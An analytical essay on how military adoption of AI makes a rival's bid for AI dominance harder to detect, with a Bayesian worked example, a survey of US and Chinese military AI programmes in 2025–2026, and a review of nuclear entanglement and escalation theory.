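Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival is making a bid for dominance at 5%, then discovers that the rival has a huge classified computing cluster. Suppose also that such a cluster appears in 90% of bids. Before armed forces adopt AI on a large scale, it appears in only 5% of innocent programmes, but after adoption it appears in 60% of them because ordinary military work needs one.

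Bayes' rule gives the chance of a bid once the observer has seen the cluster. It divides the chance of a bid with a cluster by the total chance of seeing a cluster:

Before adoption: (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

After adoption: (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.07

The same discovery that once led the observer to think a bid for dominance was almost as likely as not now barely raises its suspicion. Whether this makes an attack more or less likely depends on how suspicious the observer must be before it acts.

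| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer that acts above 5%** | | |
| Overall chance that it attacks an innocent programme | about 5% | 57% |
| Share of bids it acts against | 90% | 90% |
| **Observer that acts above 10%** | | |
| Overall chance that it attacks an innocent programme | about 5% | 0% |
| Share of bids it acts against | 90% | 0% |

The nervous observer still attacks whenever it sees a cluster, and it now sees clusters in most innocent programmes. The more patient observer never attacks, so it misses every bid for dominance. They make different mistakes because adoption has weakened the signal so much that each has to choose between attacking innocent programmes and missing real bids.

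The thresholds reflect how much harm an observer thinks it could suffer. A simple rule is to attack when the expected harm from letting a bid go ahead exceeds the expected harm from attacking an innocent rival. Under that rule, a state with a 5% threshold thinks the bid would be 19 times as harmful as a mistaken attack, and a state with a 10% threshold thinks it would be 9 times as harmful. Reasonable officials could disagree by that much, and a rival has no good way to find out which view prevails.

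AI adoption weakens deterrence under either rule, because a government considering a bid would see that abstaining protects it less from attack. Before adoption, a state faced a 90% risk of attack if it made a bid and a 5% risk if it abstained, so abstaining reduced the risk by 85 percentage points. After adoption, abstaining reduces the risk by only 30 points, from 90% to 60%, if the observer is nervous, and not at all if the observer is patient.

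The calculation leaves out several things that matter in practice. A state that no longer expected punishment might be more likely to make a bid, which would raise the 5%. A state that did make a bid might hide it in commercial data centres instead of building a classified cluster. A real intelligence agency would also look for more than one sign. To bring the estimate back to 49%, it would need a second, independent sign that was 12 times as common in bids as in innocent programmes with such clusters. Evidence of AI systems doing research with no human involvement might be that strong, but only someone inside the laboratory could easily supply it.

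### Obstacles to finding better evidence

In AI Frontiers, Arnold explains why such clues may be hard to find. He identifies four problems with the monitoring that MAIM requires, and AI adoption worsens some more than others.

One difficulty is measuring progress. Arnold doubts that chips and data centres are enough to judge it, so he would also track talent, energy and the efficient use of data. Military adoption makes chips and data centres even less reliable as signs of a bid for dominance, because it gives states another reason to acquire them. It does much less to hide a new algorithm, which was already nearly invisible.

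Monitoring is difficult because spy agencies have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States. Military adoption means agencies must also watch contractors, command centres and intelligence agencies. He thinks Chinese spies have an easier task than American ones, because security at American companies is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that places few limits on counterintelligence. Washington may therefore have to rely more than Beijing on outward signs, and adoption is hardest to tell from a bid for dominance when those signs are the main evidence.

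Spying can provoke a crisis. A spy who has learned enough to judge a rival's progress may have learned enough to copy it, and the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. If spies have to enter military networks to learn what a computing cluster is doing, the rival could also fear that they are preparing an attack on its forces. States may also spread false information to make their programmes look less advanced.

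The remaining problem is speed, which would be a problem even without military adoption. A breakthrough might come before a rival reliably understood the project. The rival would then have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking on the evidence it had, knowing that it could lose everything if it missed a real bid. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike first. Adoption makes the rival's choice worse because an agency needs more time to rule out innocent explanations.

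Poor evidence could lead officials to attack a rival that isn't seeking dominance, but it could equally make them ignore a real bid, as in the case of the patient observer. Arnold takes both errors seriously, and which is more likely depends on what leaders believe about AI.

### What leaders believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities, could tempt states into war. A state might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. The researchers set out a framework of variables that increase or reduce the pressure for preventive attack.

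The newsletter Import AI summarised the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as finding that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This makes it hard to advise a government, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may give them a reason to attack a rival, while saying little leaves them unprepared, in the hope that AI will bring stability when it arrives.

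In the illustrative calculation, belief in powerful AI matters mainly because it lowers the probability at which a government would attack. A government that believed a successful bid for dominance would be 99 times as harmful as a mistaken attack would attack if it put the chance of a bid above 1%. Before adoption, seeing no cluster would have reassured even this government, because its estimate would have fallen to about 0.6%. After adoption, fewer innocent programmes lack a cluster, so seeing none leaves the estimate at 1.3%, and the government would attack whether or not it saw one.

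RAND has also run exercises, called Day After AGI, in which participants attend a meeting run by a simulated National Security Advisor and work out how the United States should respond to a crisis involving advanced AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who saw an advantage in moving first favoured a more aggressive response. People in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences, so this is weak evidence of what a president would do. But it fits the conclusion about beliefs and suggests that officials with the same intelligence could recommend very different actions.

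Military adoption may affect these beliefs as well as the evidence. An official who sees AI improve his own army's planning and cyber operations has more reason to expect large gains from a stronger system, and to fear a rival that gets one. But regularly seeing the technology fail might make him more skeptical. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Could adoption make rivals easier to read?

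The argument so far is that adoption hides the signs of a bid for dominance, but there is a reasonable case that it also gives rivals useful information. Rivals can learn almost nothing about a model kept in a laboratory, but they can learn some of the strengths and weaknesses of one that thousands of people use. They can buy access to commercial products and test them. They can also examine models that companies release for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do. If an army uses AI in a war, its enemies and their friends will see some of what the AI can do.

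AI could help the observers too. Hickey points out that intelligence agencies already collect more images and sensor readings than their analysts can study. A model that compares many kinds of data could find a pattern that people would miss. It could also make deception harder, because a state would have to fake its photographs, radio signals and purchasing records consistently. But AI makes fakes easier to produce, and Hickey leaves open whether its overall effect on information will be good or bad.

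Kreps takes the argument further in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She worries about a long period of uncertainty over rivals' AI, drawing on the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks a quick, visible advance to AGI could be safer than a slow, secretive one, because it would shorten that period. The finished technology might then help governments avoid mistakes by simulating how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade. Governments could develop their own systems separately but agree on how to test them and present their forecasts.

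Kreps's argument assumes some transparency. Outsiders would not see a model's full design, but they would know roughly how much computing went into it and how it performed on standard tests. She hopes that tracking chips, auditing hardware and measuring energy use could provide some of this information without intrusive inspections. Brundage, in the same collection, fears that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and the editors ask whether competition would also make transparency less likely. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own could end up at a disadvantage, and that authoritarian governments may prefer secrecy.

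Kreps makes a stronger case for openness than for speed. If competition does reduce transparency, speed would make matters worse, since rivals would have less time to understand what they couldn't see. The Cold War comparison also helps her less than it first appears to, because missiles became easier to limit when their owners deployed them in a way that outsiders could recognise, and rapid development alone had not achieved that.

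Haste also might not shorten the ambiguous period by much. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which is long enough for many misunderstandings. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will be able to do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply. If he is even roughly right, the period will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

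Wide deployment removes one sign of a bid for dominance, but it also gives observers a new one. Once most large clusters serve many users, a cluster with hardly any users becomes suspicious. In the illustrative calculation, suppose that 60% of bids with a classified cluster showed no sign of ordinary use, compared with 5% of innocent programmes with such a cluster. Finding a cluster without users would then bring the estimated probability of a bid back up from 7% to 49%.

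The new signal works only if outsiders can see who is using the cluster. They often can with a commercial service, because its customers talk about it. On a classified military network, the users and their work are secret, and a state making a bid for dominance could give a few thousand officers access while reserving most of the cluster's chips for research. A rival that observes wide deployment also learns only about the models in use. A state that wanted to hide a bid would keep its best model out of service, so its army's everyday tools might look ordinary until the bid was well advanced.

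## How deeply have the United States and China built AI into their forces and economies?

Both countries use AI in their armed forces and want it throughout their economies, but outsiders know far more about the American effort. The Pentagon announces contracts and publishes strategies, and American journalists can sue for documents. Most public evidence about the Chinese armed forces comes from tenders, patents, research papers and state media, which show what capabilities they want more reliably than which ones they already have.

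A rival trying to distinguish this adoption from a bid for dominance would want to know whether each programme only uses existing AI or also helps build more capable AI, but it could judge only from what it could see.

### Commercial models in the American armed forces

The Pentagon gets its most advanced AI from commercial laboratories. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for military and office work.

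The contracts covered much more than software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Officials could brief the companies on military missions and threats, partly to inform what the companies developed and released. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and how they expected AI to develop. All four contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" (the most advanced ones) for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

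The public text doesn't make clear whether "refinement" means adapting a finished model to a military task or using lessons from military use in the next general model. The four contracts total at most $800 million, while the Pentagon puts private investment in American AI at hundreds of billions, which suggests that the contracts aren't what drives the laboratories' progress. Even so, a Chinese analyst reading the papers would learn that the armed forces and four leading laboratories had agreed to share plans.

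The Pentagon's current AI strategy dates from 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". (President Trump has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War, though only Congress can make the change official.) The Department of War (2026) set up seven projects to lead this effort. Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. Two more projects bring AI into everyday office work. The last, Project Grant, concerns deterrence, but its public description ("dynamic pressure with interpretable results") doesn't make clear what it will do.

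All seven projects look like adoption, but two other parts of the strategy tie the armed forces closely to the laboratories' progress. Hegseth wants the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of their public release and has made this a main criterion for buying them. If the Pentagon meets that target, the armed forces will be able to use whatever the laboratories release about a month later, without having to build anything. The Pentagon also plans to spend heavily on computing, from large data centres to equipment in the field. The strategy has classified annexes, so it may include more than the seven projects.

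The best-documented project is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported a total of almost 1.7 million by the start of July. That is more than half of the three million people the Pentagon built it for. Google's Gemini was the first model on the site, and ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes uses such as planning, logistics and filling in travel forms, none involving classified material.

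User totals are a poor measure of how much an army depends on AI, because someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who plans operations with it. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the only evidence of success the Pentagon had offered was how much AI was used. According to Annett and Giordano, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, thinks the department under-used AI for years. Black (2026) argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology.

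On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement described the purposes only in general terms, such as combining data and helping commanders make decisions. Senator Warren wrote that Congress had asked for the contracts and received no details of their substance. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. If an American senator can't find out what these agreements allow, Chinese analysts relying on public sources won't be able to either, though Chinese intelligence services might learn more through spying.

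### AI in recent operations

The main American system for using AI in combat is the Maven Smart System, which CDAO describes as a platform for combining sensor data and detecting objects in real time. An officer might use it to pick out vehicles or launchers in a stream of images. The software company Palantir created Maven, which by July 2025 also gave users access to commercial language models. Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, and cloud companies don't publish who their customers are or where each customer's work runs. A rival can therefore learn that Maven exists, who built it and roughly what it does, but not which data centers it depends on.

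In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept, which cites that report, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a journalist who asked that he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war. If a model's developer can't tell how an army has used it, a foreign government has little chance of finding out.

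The evidence on Venezuela is thinner. Reports linked Anthropic's model, Claude, to the American operation there in January 2026, and Anthropic denied having objected to it, but what the model did is not public. In both cases the armed forces were using a model that already existed. The operations show that commercial AI is being used to plan real attacks, which would matter to Chinese military planners, but they are not evidence of an attempt to build stronger AI.

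On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots in every service. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for the command to begin work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Congress must pass a law to create a combatant command. If it doesn't, the officials in charge expect Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has.

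The command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. This is an ordinary military aim, and the command should be fairly visible, with a four-star commander, congressional hearings and large factory orders. A rival may well find it threatening but has little reason to mistake it for a secret attempt to build superintelligence.

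### The laboratories and the state

How a rival interprets all this also depends on whether it thinks the American government controls the AI laboratories. The events of 2026 provide evidence that it does and evidence that it doesn't.

Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy called for "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract, and in late February he gave the company three days to accept them. Anthropic refused. On 3 March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, and the department's chief information officer then ordered their removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account. PYMNTS reported that some staff were reluctant to give up tools they thought better than the alternatives,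 which suggests that Claude had already become part of their daily work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled one designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second decision did not overturn the first because the two rest on different laws (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

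OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal. The contract allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside military commands. The company says it rules out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) found that the Pentagon had also sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", which would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says it rejected that clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

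In June the government went further and interfered with public model releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these steps as licensing in practice, although the President's executive order on early government access to new models disclaims any licensing requirement.

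A company under full state control would not have refused the defence secretary and taken him to court. But a planner in Beijing may care more about whether Washington could take control of a laboratory's best model in a crisis than about whether the laboratory is independent in normal times. The events of 2026 are less reassuring on that point, because the government found a willing supplier within a day and kept two models off the market for nearly three weeks.

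Personal ties strengthen the impression that AI companies are close to the US government. Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, previously coordinated the Biden administration's strategy for technological competition with China, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Companies in most regulated industries hire former officials, so his hiring is weak evidence of state control, but a foreign analyst could easily find and quote it.

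The White House accord of 29 September set out a more cooperative relationship. Technology companies promised independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorised access, and President Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. The companies' commitments are voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could one day help a rival judge what the laboratories are doing, but only if someone shares the results.

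On the same day, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching American documents for signs of a superintelligence project will now find the term used for ordinary software.

### China's army and the AI Plus plan

Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentised", with AI changing it as thoroughly as engines and computer networks did. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is developing swarms of drones that can find and track targets and coordinate their attacks. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to direct it. Paul Scharre describes this idea and a similar American one, "hyperwar", in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In AI research, "singularity" usually suggests runaway superintelligence, so an American reader could mistake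 the Chinese theory about the speed of battle for a plan to build such a system.

The public record of what the PLA has bought is patchy. A Reuters review of two years of patents, tenders and research papers, apparently carried by the Taipei Times (2025), found work on military planning and on the quick analysis of satellite and drone images. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, but Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had supplied them. State media have published pictures of military drills with armed robot dogs made by Unitree, a commercial robotics company. Landship Information Technology fits AI systems into military vehicles, including those of the arms maker Norinco.

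These examples show that the PLA, like the Pentagon, draws on commercial suppliers, but not how many of its units use AI or how well the systems work. State media have reason to exaggerate, and a tender may never lead to a delivery.

Open models make Chinese adoption harder to track in one respect. At least seven Chinese developers produce advanced systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, and many of their models are free to download. A military unit can download one without a contract or purchase that a foreign analyst could find, but American researchers can also test the same model.

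China's AI plans for the civilian economy are broader than anything the PLA has announced. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan for bringing AI into industry, science, government and daily life. Under the plan, China would have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 builds on AI Plus and calls for a national network of computing power and for AI to change how scientists do research. The network closely resembles the nationwide cloud service that American analysts mistake for a surge in AI development in Arnold's hypothetical case. Estimates of government spending on these plans are unreliable.

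The United States has no single plan of this kind and relies more on private investment. Like the Chinese plan for science, its Genesis Mission is building a shared computing platform for research, which the Pentagon also intends to use. Of the two countries' civilian programmes, these science projects come closest to helping build more capable AI, because a system that speeds up research in general may also speed up AI research.

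### What a rival could learn from each programme

| Programme | Does it use existing AI or help build better AI? | What could a rival see? |
|---|---|---|
| US contracts with four laboratories, 2025 | Mostly use, though the terms allow "refinement" of frontier models | The companies, the maximum value and some terms |
| GenAI.mil | Use | Which models it offers, user totals and typical tasks |
| US agreements for classified networks | Use, as far as anyone outside knows | The suppliers, but little about the work |
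| Maven Smart System | Use | Its purpose and makers, but not where it runs |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Mostly use, in drones and robots | Commanders, budgets, orders and eventually the drones |
| US military computing expansion | Could do either | Buildings and power supply, but not what the chips are doing |
| PLA purchases of AI | Mostly use, on thin evidence | Tenders, patents and drills, but seldom deliveries |
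| AI Plus and the Chinese computing network | Mostly use, but the network could train models | Official targets and construction |
| Chinese open models | Companies build new models that anyone can then use | Released models in detail, unreleased ones hardly at all |

The least worrying uses of AI are the easiest for foreign analysts to see. They can read about travel forms and count drones, but they can't see what a data centre is computing, which might reveal a bid for dominance. Scharre pointed out in 2021 that nobody can count AI systems as they count ships or ballistic missiles. Budgets don't help much either. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget, but even a precise figure would leave out the private money that pays for most advances.

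Neither government has announced a military programme to build superintelligence, but the table also shows why this proves little. The American government may not need such a programme, because American laboratories are trying to build more powerful AI with private money, and the 30-day rule would give the armed forces each new model soon after its release.

### How each side reads the other

Some Chinese military researchers have treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, an American company, as achievements of the American state. DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world champion, Ke Jie, the following year at Wuzhen in China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a finding by Xiao (2025) that these researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's capabilities and the power of the American state. Xiao concluded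 that they regarded private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

Patell and Guest use this finding to warn that rivals may believe laboratories have close ties to government even when those ties are weak. AlphaGo's matches took place years before Google agreed to put its models on classified networks. A Chinese researcher who infers such ties today can cite signed contracts, so the belief is less mistaken than it was.

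Chinese academics track these agreements. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an article on the limits of American military AI, appeared within six weeks of the Pentagon's May announcement. It lists the eight companies and the classified networks involved, and repeats the official account of what the AI is for, which comes from the press release that Warren found uninformative.

American analysts often see China in a similar way. *Red Lines* portrays the Communist Party as erasing the boundaries between state, army and private business. This view has some basis, because Chinese technology companies have legal obligations to the state. But if each government regards the other's companies as arms of the state, it will treat their new commercial models and data centres as moves by its rival. A huge number of activities could then look like part of a bid for dominance.

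The two sides may differ more in how they expect the contest to unfold. Mazarr, whose plan for mutual assurance depends on gradual progress, reports that Chinese experts expect a slower competition and do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. He says they consider applying AI and spreading it through society as important as having the best model, and expect open models, though less powerful, to help China win users and influence around the world.

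Mazarr's early 2026 account is a second-hand summary of "most reports" on Chinese official thinking, so it can't prove what Xi Jinping believes now. But Chinese policy fits it well. AI Plus is a plan for using AI, and a government that expected a single breakthrough to decide everything would probably have put less effort into bringing AI into factories and public services. Delaney's report that influential people in China doubt language models will lead to superintelligence also supports it.

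There is also evidence that China's interest in AI extends beyond applications. China Brief (2025) traces official interest in more general AI to a 2017 State Council plan, which set a goal of systems with "strong generalization capabilities". The next year, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and urged scientists to strengthen basic theory. A research goal is far from a crash programme, but Beijing has wanted more general AI since before ChatGPT was released.

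China's emphasis on applications could also change. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth as leaders' view of their own technological position changed. A country with fewer advanced chips has good reason to stress applications, whatever it believes about superintelligence. If China's leaders came to think they could take the lead, or that the United States was about to gain a permanent lead, they might decide that having the best model mattered more. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change minds on both sides.

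American officials speak much more often of a race. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and treats an "AI arms race" as fact. Scharre had rejected that term in 2021 because military spending on AI was far too small to fit the usual definition. He thought countries were competing to adopt a general technology, much as they once competed to industrialise. The stated goal of Hegseth's strategy is "Military AI Dominance", which in context means keeping a lead in putting AI to military use, though a Chinese official might reasonably be unsure that it means nothing more. In July 2026, the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a similar plan.

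Washington is also uncertain about China's progress in AI. Before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, OpenAI told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that neither government has much reason to reveal its progress or its problems, so the real state of the competition tends to become visible only through events like DeepSeek's release. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China also has unreleased models, and that the gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

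American intelligence agencies concluded in their 2026 threat assessment that China aims to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That goal fits the gradual contest Mazarr describes, since a country can gain influence by getting others to use its models. But an American official who thinks in terms of a race may treat 2030 as a deadline for building the most powerful system. A Chinese official who thinks applications will decide the contest may make a different mistake, watching the Pentagon's drones and its 1.7 million chatbot users closely but paying too little attention to what the laboratories are developing.

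## What has nuclear command and control shown about entanglement?

A country fighting a conventional war may rely on some of the same satellites, radars and bases that it would need in a nuclear war. An enemy that attacks them to win the conventional war may appear to be preparing for a nuclear one. Strategists call this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems entanglement. *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (Acton, 2019) traces the term to the political scientist John Steinbruner, who pointed out in 2000 that radars vital to Russia's nuclear deterrent would stand close to any fighting in Central Europe. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, has since worked out in detail how a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it.

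### What the command systems do

A government can't rely on nuclear weapons unless it can see an attack coming and get orders to its forces. Command, control, communication and intelligence (C3I) systems do both. Early-warning satellites and ground radars watch for missile launches. Communication satellites, radio transmitters and specially equipped aircraft carry orders to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Surveillance systems also search for the enemy's weapons, including missiles that move by road.

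Much of this equipment also serves conventional forces. American early-warning satellites can detect a conventional missile heading for Europe and alert the defences that might shoot it down. Russian radars that warn of a nuclear attack also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites, according to *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018). Radars in China's air-defence network protect both its nuclear and conventional forces. Nuclear and conventional forces can easily share equipment because launch sensors can't distinguish between types of warhead and radio links can carry any kind of order.

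The United States has few of these systems to spare. Once older equipment retires, it will depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. A handful of ground stations and aircraft provide backup.

### Three kinds of entanglement

Acton, Arbatov and colleagues (2017), in *Entanglement*, use the word for three situations, which often occur together.

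Some weapons can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that accepts both, as Acton, Li and Zhao note in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*. An American commander who destroyed a DF-26 battery to protect a naval base might unknowingly destroy part of China's nuclear force. This problem dates back to the first tactical nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, Norway and Denmark had only conventional versions of the Honest John, an American rocket, but War on the Rocks recounts that their leaders feared an enemy would assume Washington had secretly stored nuclear warheads nearby.

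Nuclear and conventional forces may also share bases and support. Russia keeps its nuclear-armed submarines and strategic bombers alongside conventionally armed warships and aircraft, so an attack on the conventional forces could also hit the nuclear ones. Some Chinese missile bases command both nuclear and conventional brigades.

Finally, non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear forces or the C3I systems that support them. During the Cold War, an attacker generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's command and warning systems. Today it might use a precise conventional missile, an anti-satellite weapon or malicious code. A bunker that handles only nuclear orders is still entangled in this sense if a conventional missile can threaten it.

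### Posen, Talmadge and Acton

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a state whose nuclear forces came under heavy conventional attack might respond with nuclear weapons, in anything from a demonstration shot to an all-out exchange. He also thought that a government trying to protect its weapons might put them on alert or let lower-ranking officers launch them, which would make an accident more likely.

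Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) applies the idea to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. It argues that Chinese leaders could fear, quite reasonably, that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear deterrent, because the American campaign would probably include strikes on missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems. China might then see limited nuclear use as its least bad option, either to gain a military advantage or to coerce the United States.

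Talmadge's analysis of the military hardware is fairly reassuring. She finds that even an intense American campaign would be unlikely to threaten China's intercontinental missiles directly, and that China has some backup command systems. She worries that Chinese leaders might believe otherwise once the bombing began. Leveringhaus (2017) points out in *Article Review 85* that the evidence for this is thin. The Chinese views that Talmadge cites are at least a decade old and come from scholars and former officers, not from the people who would make the decision. Her historical example is the 1969 border conflict, when she believes China tested a nuclear weapon and put others on alert because it expected a Soviet attack. Leveringhaus calls the example controversial because historians have not fully explored the archives, and notes that China was just emerging from the fiercest phase of the Cultural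 Revolution.

Posen and Talmadge were mainly concerned with attacks on nuclear forces and the systems near them. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, turned to C3I equipment in space or far from the battlefield. He also asked how the United States might react to Chinese or Russian attacks, which analysts had barely considered since the Cold War. He worried most about what he calls incidental attacks, in which one side strikes a system to weaken the enemy's conventional operations and also weakens its nuclear command, because the system serves both.

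### Acton's routes to escalation

Crisis instability is the oldest of the three routes that Acton describes. It arises when a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons. Suppose that in a conventional war the United States destroys a Russian early-warning radar because the radar is helping Russia to attack American satellites. Moscow can't be sure of the reason, and it would also expect to lose the radar just before an attack on its nuclear forces. It might move its mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use. Washington could interpret any of these steps as a sign that Russia was about to use nuclear weapons first, and respond in turn. In an extreme case, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

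A country that has no fear of losing its arsenal can still escalate through misinterpreted warning, in which it mistakes a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear attack. Acton's main example is an attack on American early-warning satellites:

1. Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe.
2. American satellites detect the launches and alert missile defences, which intercept many of the missiles.
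3. Russia attacks the satellites so that more of its missiles will get through.
4. The United States loses some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack on its own territory and to intercept the incoming missiles.
5. American officials conclude that Russia has blinded them in order to carry out a limited nuclear strike.
6. They respond with nuclear threats, with conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia, or possibly with nuclear weapons.

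Russia's decision in the third step makes military sense, and so does American alarm in the fifth. Only the fourth step depends on entanglement. If separate satellites supported the European defences, Russia could attack those satellites and leave the nuclear warning system alone. Acton thinks direct nuclear use in the last step is less likely than the other responses. But a strike deep inside Russia could itself be very dangerous if the United States had previously kept its attacks near the front.

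The same attack could also lead to escalation through what Acton calls the damage-limitation window. If a nuclear war began, the United States would try to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible before launch and intercept the rest. It would need surveillance systems to find mobile missiles and early-warning systems to direct its defences. As those systems failed, American officials might fear that they would no longer be able to limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear. This would put them under pressure to act sooner, even if they did not think a Russian nuclear strike was imminent.

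Some readers took this to mean that the United States could disarm Russia or China. Acton later added a preface saying he believes the opposite. Damage limitation would almost certainly fail, but the United States openly plans for it, and political leaders may not understand how poor its chances are. The damage-limitation window is the most speculative of the three routes because it requires leaders to take serious risks to preserve an option worth very little, whereas misinterpreted warning requires only that they misread a real attack.

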